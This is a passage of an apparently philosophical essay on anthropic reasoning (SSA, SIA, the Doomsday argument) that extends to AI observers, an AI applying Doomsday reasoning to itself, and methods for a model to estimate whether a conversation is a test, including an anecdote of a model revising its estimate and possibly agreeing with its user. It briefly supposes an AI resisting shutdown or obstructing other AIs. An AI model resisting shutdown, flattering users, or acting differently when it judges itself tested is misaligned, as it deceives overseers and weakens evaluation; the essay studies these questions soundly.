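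This is a natural rule, but it is hard to decide what counts as background information. Our full information identifies each of us by name and date of birth, which leaves a class of one and makes typicality useless. To test a theory against a physical constant that we have already measured, we have to set the measurement aside and decide what other information to set aside with it. Keeping the results from human particle accelerators, for instance, would exclude a Jovian, who wouldn't have them. Friederich accepts that there is probably no single best recipe for this. He recommends leaving out information so that we can still work out who is in the class and justify a prior for each theory. This advice is useful to cosmologists, but two of them could follow it carefully and end up with different classes.

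In a later paper, Srednicki and Hartle proposed pairing each physical theory with an assumption about which observer we are likely to be, and testing each pair as a unit against the data. Friederich objects that there is no true probability of being one observer rather than another, because each of us simply is a particular person. Data therefore cannot reveal such a probability in the way that repeated tosses reveal a coin's bias. A prisoner who learns that her cell is blue should update her beliefs about which prisoner she is, but she has not learned whether "I am typical" was a good theory.

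### Fair coins, missing people and solipsism

SSA can also conflict with known chances. Suppose only one person exists, and a fair coin will be tossed. If it lands tails, a million more people will come into existence, and if it lands heads, no more will. If her reference class includes future people, SSA implies that she should be almost certain of heads, because she would be very unlikely to be the first person if the coin landed tails. By the same reasoning, if she resolved to create a million people unless it rained tomorrow, she should expect rain.

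Bostrom answers that SSA concerns what a person should believe and implies no physical influence on the coin or the weather. That removes the suggestion of magic, but she would still bet her savings on rain without any meteorological reason to. Bostrom therefore wants a reference class that changes with the observer-moment. Someone who uses a single wide class has to accept the bet, as Leslie was willing to do.

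SSA also treats people who have died differently from people who never existed, which is questionable. Suppose a machine creates ten people in the dark, one in a red room and nine in blue rooms. After an hour it tosses a coin. On heads it kills the nine in the blue rooms, and on tails it kills the one in the red room. A survivor should give herself a 10% chance of being in the red room, since she started at 10% and her chance of survival was one half in either color of room.

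Now suppose the machine tosses the coin first and creates only the people who would have survived. SIA still gives 10%. SSA gives 50%, because it treats the reasoner as certain to exist on either outcome. The same people end up alive and see the same things in both versions, but SSA's probability differs by 40 percentage points depending on whether the other people died or were never created.

A defender of SSA can say that the survivor has learned something by surviving, whereas nobody can learn that she was never created. Bostrom similarly argues that SIA would be correct if a messenger had picked a possible person at random and then checked whether she existed, but nobody receives the news that she doesn't. This explains why someone might treat the two versions differently, but not why a person should assume that she, in particular, would have existed however the coin landed.

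Lacki argues that SSA leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Suppose someone gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If she is the only observer, a randomly chosen observer is certain to be her. If about 100 billion people have lived, the chance is 1 in 100 billion. The odds on solipsism therefore rise from one in a billion to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The conclusion is stronger if observer-moments replace people. Counting each 100 seconds of life as one moment and an average life as ten years (the historical mean, which infant deaths pull down), Lacki finds that the odds that only the present moment exists rise by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷.

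The best answer, which Lacki himself gives, is to describe the solipsistic hypothesis in more detail. A lone observer could have imagined many different lives. If she was equally likely to imagine each of 100 billion, her chance of imagining this one is also 1 in 100 billion. The likelihoods are then equal, so the probability of solipsism stays at one in a billion. SSA survives this form of the objection, but only if the user specifies what each hypothesis predicts about the person doing the reasoning.

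Lacki then applies the same approach to the Doomsday argument. A 60-billionth human, with her life and memories, exists both in theories that give humanity a long future and in theories that give it a short one. In his framework, facts about which observer one is do not directly count for or against a physical theory.

### Whether rationality requires any answer

The philosopher Emily Adlam denies that rationality requires any particular credence about which observer one is. If she is right, SSA and SIA are both optional, and there is no correct reference class.

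The usual way to show that a credence is irrational is to show that betting on it loses money, but this works badly for Sleeping Beauty. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. On tails she bets twice and wins $4, and on heads she loses $3, so she gains an average of 50 cents per experiment. If the experimenters honour only one bet per experiment, she loses an average of 50 cents. The right decision depends on how many bets count, and Beauty can work it out on Sunday from the coin's known chance of one half, without deciding what to believe when she wakes.

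It is also not obvious what a person should be indifferent between. SSA spreads probability evenly over observers, and the strong version spreads it evenly over observer-moments. Neal points out that one could also count intellectual communities. There were many in the past, there is only one today, and there would be many again if civilisation collapsed. A civilisation spread across the galaxy would probably remain a single community. If we count communities, the Doomsday argument therefore makes colonising the galaxy *more* likely.

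The dungeon thought experiment is the best answer to Adlam. No rule of logic forbids a prisoner from being 90% confident that her cell is red, but she seems to be making a mistake, and most of the prisoners would be wrong if they all shared her view. Scientists in a large universe also need some way to say that their measurements are probably not flukes.

These examples support a limited requirement. In the dungeon, everyone agrees on how many prisoners there are, and each prisoner is unsure only which one they are. Bostrom observes that all the paradoxical results arise when the hypotheses disagree about the total number of observers. One can reasonably insist on 90% in the dungeon while doubting that rationality requires any particular answer to the Doomsday argument.

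### When mediocrity is sound

Mediocrity is sound when a known process makes each member of the class equally likely to be the one observed. Suppose an archivist outside human history has a complete, numbered register of everyone who will ever live. She doesn't know how long it is, and gives a 5% probability to 200 billion names and 95% to 200 trillion. She draws one name at random, and it is number 60 billion. She should now be 98% confident that the register is the short one, because a draw from the long one would almost always have produced a much higher number. The arithmetic is the same as in the Doomsday argument, but here it is justified because the register defines the class and the random draw gives every name the same chance.

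Lacki agrees that the Doomsday argument can work for an outside observer like this. He explains the difference with two variations on Sleeping Beauty. In both, the experimenters have chosen either a short run, with one awakening on Monday, or a long run. In the first variation, a participant in the long run wakes on either Monday or Tuesday, but not both. Learning that it is Monday favours the short run by two to one, because in the long run she might have woken on Tuesday instead. In the second variation, a participant in the long run wakes on both days. She therefore wakes on Monday in either run, and Lacki argues that learning it is Monday shouldn't by itself favour the short run.

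The archivist's draw is like the run with one awakening, because drawing one name meant not drawing any of the others. Human births are like the run with two awakenings, because trillions of future births wouldn't prevent anyone from having already been born. A supporter of SSA will reply that the participant who wakes on both days still doesn't know which awakening she is in, and should treat it as a random one. But that assumption is the one in dispute, and the experimenters didn't choose an awakening at random.

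The mediocrity assumption can fail even when there is a real draw. If the archivist's assistant shows her only names from before the year 2100, she can't infer anything about the register's length from a low number. She would first have to find out how he chose the names.

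## Whether AI systems count as observers, and what an AI can infer from its own case

The archivist's register lists every human who will ever live. If some AI systems are conscious, a register of all observers would have to list them too, and they could easily outnumber humans. Some people think we can already tell from our own case whether they will.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will probably never create an AI far more intelligent than humans. If they create one, many more will follow, and these AIs will have most of the conscious experience there ever is. But we should expect our own minds to be fairly typical, and we are human, so such AIs probably won't dominate. A blog post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, also starts from how surprising it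 would be to find ourselves human if conscious AIs came to dominate, but treats this as slight evidence that AIs will fill the future without being conscious. The post leans more toward the view that anthropic reasoning is a poor way to predict a civilisation's future from inside it.

Suppose 200 billion humans will ever live, and someone gives a 50% probability to there also being 200 trillion conscious AIs and 50% to there being none. If her reference class is all observers, then under SSA her chance of being human is 1 in 1,001 if the AIs exist and 1 if they don't, so her probability that there will be none rises to 99.9%. If the class contains only humans, she is certain to be human either way, and the probability stays at 50%. SIA also gives 50%, because 200 billion observers are in her situation on both hypotheses. Her birth rank makes no difference, since the total number of humans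 is the same on both.

The 99.9% doesn't favour Pereira's explanation over the blog post's. Suppose someone starts with 50% for conscious AIs, 30% for advanced AIs that aren't conscious and 20% for no advanced AIs. SSA over all observers leaves her with about 60% for unconscious AIs and 40% for none, the same 3:2 ratio she started with.

### Replies to the argument

Pereira defends this kind of reasoning with cases where it works. In one, taken from Leslie, experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one. A recipient who doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, since 5,000 of the 5,003 recipients would win that bet. This is right, but the number of recipients is known, so, as in the dungeon, the recipient is uncertain only about which recipient they are. The argument about AIs compares hypotheses whose totals differ by a factor of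 1,001, and SSA's answer then depends on the choice of reference class.

A commenter on the blog post objects to the near-certainty. If the two hypotheses are equally probable and every human concludes that there are no conscious AIs, the humans will be wrong half the time. Another commenter answers that hardly any *observers* would be wrong, because nearly all of them would be AIs. But those AIs know that they are AIs, so they face a much easier question, and their correct answers give a human no reason to trust her own answer.

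SIA gives 50% only if she is sure that she is human. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, argue that a simulated person who can't tell that she is simulated belongs in the same class as the original. If someone knows that 100 computers will each run a copy of her brain tonight, then tomorrow she should put the odds at 100 to 1 that she is one of the copies. Now suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 200 trillion AIs is a simulated human of this kind. There are then 400 billion observers in her situation under the AI hypothesis and 200 billion under "none", so SIA lowers the probability of "none" from 50% to 33%. SSA over all observers still gives 99.8%. Pereira doubts that simulated people will be common enough to matter much, because simulating a detailed world leaves less computing power for the minds in it.

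Other animals are a problem for the argument too. If they are conscious, they outnumber us enormously, so it should already be surprising to be human. Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, accepts this reasoning and concludes that most animals aren't conscious. He estimates that the number of animals of a given body mass m falls in proportion to m^(−3/2). The chance that a random animal weighs more than 10 kilograms is therefore

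(10 kg / m₀)^(−1/2),

where m₀ is the mass of the smallest conscious animal. If m₀ is a microgram, roughly the mass of a tiny worm, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Standish finds the evidence against consciousness in all mammals much weaker, because the smallest mammal weighs about two grams.

Standish, who is Australian, considers the objection that his reasoning would wrongly lead an Australian to conclude that Chinese people lack consciousness, since China has about 50 times as many people as Australia. He answers that about 80% of people are not Chinese, so not being Chinese is unsurprising. By Bayes' theorem, it raises the odds that Chinese people aren't conscious by a factor of only 1.25, which is trivial compared with everything we know about other people. But the hypothesis that *only* Australians are conscious gains a factor of about 250, and people of any small nation could make the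 same argument about themselves. That conclusion remains absurd because its prior is tiny. Many people give unconscious AI a substantial prior, so for them a factor of 1,001 is enough to settle the question.

To account for animals, Pereira instead weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind having it, so that one human can count for many mice. This strengthens the argument against AIs. If each AI counts 1,000 times as much as a human, the factor rises from about a thousand to about a million. Pereira admits nobody knows whether human minds are large enough to make up for the number of animals, but he hopes a theory of consciousness will provide a way to measure the size of a mind.

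However, he adopts this weighting because humans wouldn't be typical without it, and someone else who wanted humans to be typical in a world full of AIs could choose a different one. Schneider and Olum mention, without much enthusiasm, that a human brain is so redundant that it might count as many duplicate observers. If each human counted 1,000 times and each AI once, the probability of "none" would fall from 99.9% to 67%.

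There are also more ordinary ways to find out whether an AI is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) scores language models, chickens, humans and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA on many indicators of consciousness, using expert surveys for the first two and the researchers' own answers for the others. Suppose a much better study gave a 90% chance that the 200 trillion AIs would be conscious. SSA over all observers would cut that to 0.9%, even if nobody found a fault in the study. This is the presumptuous philosopher's mistake, except that it favors fewer observers instead of more, and it seems to me a good reason to reject the 99.9%.

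### An AI's place in the sequence of AIs

An AI could also apply the Doomsday argument to itself. Suppose its reference class is all the AIs that will ever exist, and N of them have existed so far. Under SSA, the chance that the total will exceed k × N is 1/k, so the AI should be 95% confident that the total will stay below 20N. If the running total doubles every year, it will reach 20N in about 4.3 years (log₂ 20). By the same formula, there is an even chance at any moment that the running total will never double again. An AI that believed this might resist being shut down, or try to stop people from building other AIs.

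Suppose the running total doubles every year for ten years, from 1 million to 1,024 million, and then stops for good. If every AI predicts that the total will never double again, the prediction is wrong for the first nine years. But 512 million of the AIs appear in the last year, so half of all the AIs are right. A defender of SSA will cite the half that are right, and a critic will reply that nobody knows whether the doubling will end soon. SIA removes the effect, as it does for humans.

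The AI must also decide which later systems belong in its class. If it counts only language models, the class could end because developers switch to a better design, which would not be a catastrophe for AI. If it also counts humans, the limit changes. The next table uses invented figures, with 109 billion humans born so far.

| What counts as an observer | Number so far | Doubling time | Time until 20 times as many |
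|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1,000 | 2 years | 8.6 years |
| Each conversation | 10 billion | 6 months | 2.2 years |
| Each conversation and each human | 119 billion | 6 months for conversations | 3.9 years |

Multiplying the number of observers by a constant would not change how fast the class grows. If every conversation contained 1,000 observers, the class would be 1,000 times as large but would still take 2.2 years to grow twentyfold. Whether we count models or conversations does matter, because their numbers grow at different rates.

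### What counts as one AI

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares candidates for what has the mind, if anything does, when a language model runs. For example, a company might run one model on 1,000 machines, each handling 50 conversations at once, with 400 tokens (words or parts of words) produced so far by the model in each conversation.

| Candidate | Count | An objection to it |
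|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | It is an abstract object, and it behaves very differently in different contexts |
| Each machine running it | 1,000 | One conversation can move between machines in different cities |
| The model in each conversation | 50,000 | A conversation that switches models would contain two minds |
| Each step that produces a token | 20 million | The steps share a great deal of information |

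In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers favours treating the thread of a conversation as the individual, which stays the same even if the company switches models partway through. Jonathan Birch thinks that successive steps have too little in common for any mind to last through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward much more than the text. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, 64,000 channels carry information from the first 100 tokens to the next one. They therefore prefer to treat the model in each conversation as the individual, rather than the thread or the single step.

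They also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona, a character that training makes a model likely to adopt. On one version, the same helpful assistant might be present in all 50,000 conversations. They accept that there may be no single correct way to count. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, finds a similar problem in the hardware. A group of chips often interleaves the computations for many chats, and he argues that one can coherently hold either that the group contains many minds or that it contains at most one.

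It is also unclear whether identical copies count as separate observers. Schneider and Olum imagine a computer that does every calculation twice for reliability. If copies count separately, it contains two observers, and an engineer's choice about hardware changes the odds. Counting identical copies as one observer has stranger results. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 identical simulated people, and each group bets on a different horse in a ten-horse race. Before the race, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of winning. Afterwards, the program makes each of the 100 winners slightly different, in ways they can't notice. The winners now count as 100 observers, while each of the nine losing groups still counts as one, so everyone should be 92% confident of having won. Schneider and Olum conclude that copies count separately, although they find that this makes it hard to exclude from the count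 a computer that only replays a recorded simulation.

An AI therefore can't calculate a Doomsday figure from the record of past AIs alone. It first has to choose a unit to count, and philosophers disagree about which unit is right.

### Whether this conversation is a test

An AI can avoid most of these problems by estimating how likely its current conversation is to be a test. It doesn't have to be conscious to make this estimate, and the unit is the conversation. Suppose a model has the following conversations in a month.

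| Class of conversations | Tests | Real | Share that are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| User asks whether it is a test | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| User asks, and there is a long personal history | 9 | 90 | 9% |

The question appears in 9% of tests and 0.01% of real conversations, so it multiplies the odds of a test by 900. Among the conversations that contain the question, 1% of the tests and 90% of the real ones have a long history, so a long history divides the odds by 90. A model that sees both should put the probability of a test at 9%, because the third class takes into account all the evidence the table gives the model, and the counts are known.

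Repeated tests should count separately here. If the 900 tests are nine prompts that the developer ran 100 times each, counting identical runs as one would lower the share of tests from 90% to 8%. But a model that answered "test" whenever a user asked would be right in 900 of the 1,000 conversations, and its estimate should match that frequency.

SSA and SIA give the same probability for every row if SSA's class is the conversations in that row. They can differ only when the model is unsure of the counts. Suppose 100 real conversations contain the question, and the number of tests containing it is equally likely to be 900 or 9,900. The probability that the model is in a test is 90% under the first count and 99% under the second. If SSA's class is the conversations with the question, SSA gives the average, 94.5%. SIA gives more weight to the larger count, which gives 98.2%. SSA over all the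 model's conversations also gives about 98.2%, because having the question at all is then evidence that such conversations are common.

### Claude Opus 4.7's three estimates

In the blog post *Can Anthropic’s Models Reason Anthropically*, the author asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the probability that their conversation was part of an evaluation. The model first answered about 0.35. The author then suggested that most prompts of this kind come from tests and asked what a "naive SIA" calculation would give. The model guessed that testers send such a prompt 1,000 to 100,000 times a year and ordinary users 10 to 100 times. It took the ratio to be about 1,000 to 1 and answered 0.999.

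It then rejected that class as too broad. The conversation included detailed records of the user's earlier work, and the model reasoned that testers would rarely go to the trouble of inventing them. It settled on 0.45 for similar prompts with such records.

The move from 0.999 to 0.45 resembles the move from 90% to 9% in the table, but it is based on guesses instead of counts. The model's own ranges allow odds from 10 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, or a probability between 91% and 99.99%. For the probability to fall from 0.999 to 0.45, such a history would have to be about 1,200 times as common among the real conversations as among the tests, and nobody has checked whether it is.

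Calling 0.999 an SIA result is also misleading, because it is the share of tests in one class, and SSA gives the same share for that class once the counts are fixed. SIA would count only the conversations in the model's exact situation, including the history, so 0.45 is closer to what SIA requires.

The post presents the final answer as the model correcting its own reasoning. That may be right, but the blogger had just suggested that the correct number was higher. Elsewhere in the post, the blogger distrusts models' reports of consciousness partly because models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, and the same doubt applies here. We also can't say which estimate was closest, because it is unclear whether a blogger's probing counts as an evaluation. The exchange is one anecdote, useful mainly for showing how far a change of reference class can move an estimate.

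### Turning the guesses into estimates

The developer could supply the missing counts, at least for its own tests, but it would have to keep them current because they can change quickly. For example, if it replays each of the 90 real conversations in the table's last row once with the same model, as in a deployment simulation, the number of tests rises from 9 to 99, and their share rises from 9% to 52%. If the replay is perfect, the AI can't use anything in the conversation to improve on that figure.

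Someone would also have to show that the model's estimates are calibrated. For example, about 30% of the conversations it rates as 30% likely to be tests should be tests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that measuring calibration requires only a stated confidence and a correct answer for each case. The recent model releases it reviewed report results on dozens of benchmarks but don't report calibration.

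Published measurements of evaluation awareness don't show whether a model's estimates of the chance that it is being tested are calibrated. Li and colleagues asked up to 20 yes-or-no questions about each transcript and used the share of "test" answers as a score. A score of 0.7 therefore means that 70% of the answers were "test", not necessarily that the transcript had a 70% chance of being a test. Their main measure, AUROC, depends only on how the scores rank the transcripts. A model that gave every test 0.9 and every real conversation 0.8 would get a perfect AUROC, even if only 1% of its conversations were tests. The 15–55% that Baek and colleagues found can't show calibration either, because their experiment had no real deployment to compare it with.

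A model calibrated on a balanced set of transcripts wouldn't stay calibrated in ordinary use. Suppose half the transcripts are tests, and certain signs correctly lead the model to estimate a 90% chance that it is being tested. In traffic with one test per 100 real conversations, the same signs would justify an estimate of only 8%. The developer therefore has to check the estimates on a mix of tests and real conversations that matches the one where the model will be used.

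One way to do this is with the Brier score, which averages the squared error of the estimates. Lower scores are better. On the 99 conversations in the table's last row, always saying 9% would score 0.08 and always saying 45% would score 0.21. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score for multiple-choice questions and counts a refusal to answer as a random guess, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

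If a developer running this check adds the question "Is this a test?" to a real conversation, she turns it into a test. Li and colleagues avoid this by asking about a finished transcript, but judging a transcript is a different task from judging one's own conversation. To check how well an AI judges its own conversation, she needs conversations in which users asked the question unprompted, and in the example there are only 100 of those a month.
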